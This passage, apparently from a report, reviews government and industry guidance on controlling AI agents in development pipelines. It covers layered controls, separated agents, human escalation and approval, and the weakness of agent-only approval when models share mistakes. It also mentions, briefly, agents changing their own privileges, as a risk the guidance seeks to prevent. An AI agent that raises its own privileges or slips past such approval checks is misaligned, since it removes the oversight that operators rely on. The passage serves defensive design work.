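The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand. It covers agents in general rather than CI in particular, but much of its advice fits GitHub's design. It recommends that organisations use several overlapping controls, give different functions to separate agents, strictly limit what passes between those agents, and prevent agents from changing their own privileges. It also recommends that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person.

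The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Yang's results are a reason for caution about approval by agents alone, since models that agree may all be making the same mistake. Their agreement would be better evidence that an action is safe if the approvers included a fixed rule or a conventional scanner.

There is little guidance specifically for agents in development pipelines. The US standards agency NIST (2025) has published an early draft on secure development pipelines. It is also planning sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems, according to THE Journal's *Proposed NIST Cybersecurity Guidelines Aim to Safeguard AI Systems* (2025), and in February 2026 it started a wider programme on standards for AI agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant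 Instructions* (Balter and Wheeler, 2025) introduces OpenSSF's guide to asking a code assistant for secure code. Neither organisation appears to have published a guide to running agents in CI, so the most specific public advice comes from GitHub, which sells the service it describes.

The six agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that a person should review, approve and monitor what agents do. An agent that can publish software unsupervised overnight meets neither condition, but one that proposes documentation fixes overnight can come close to meeting both if a developer reads its pull requests in the morning.
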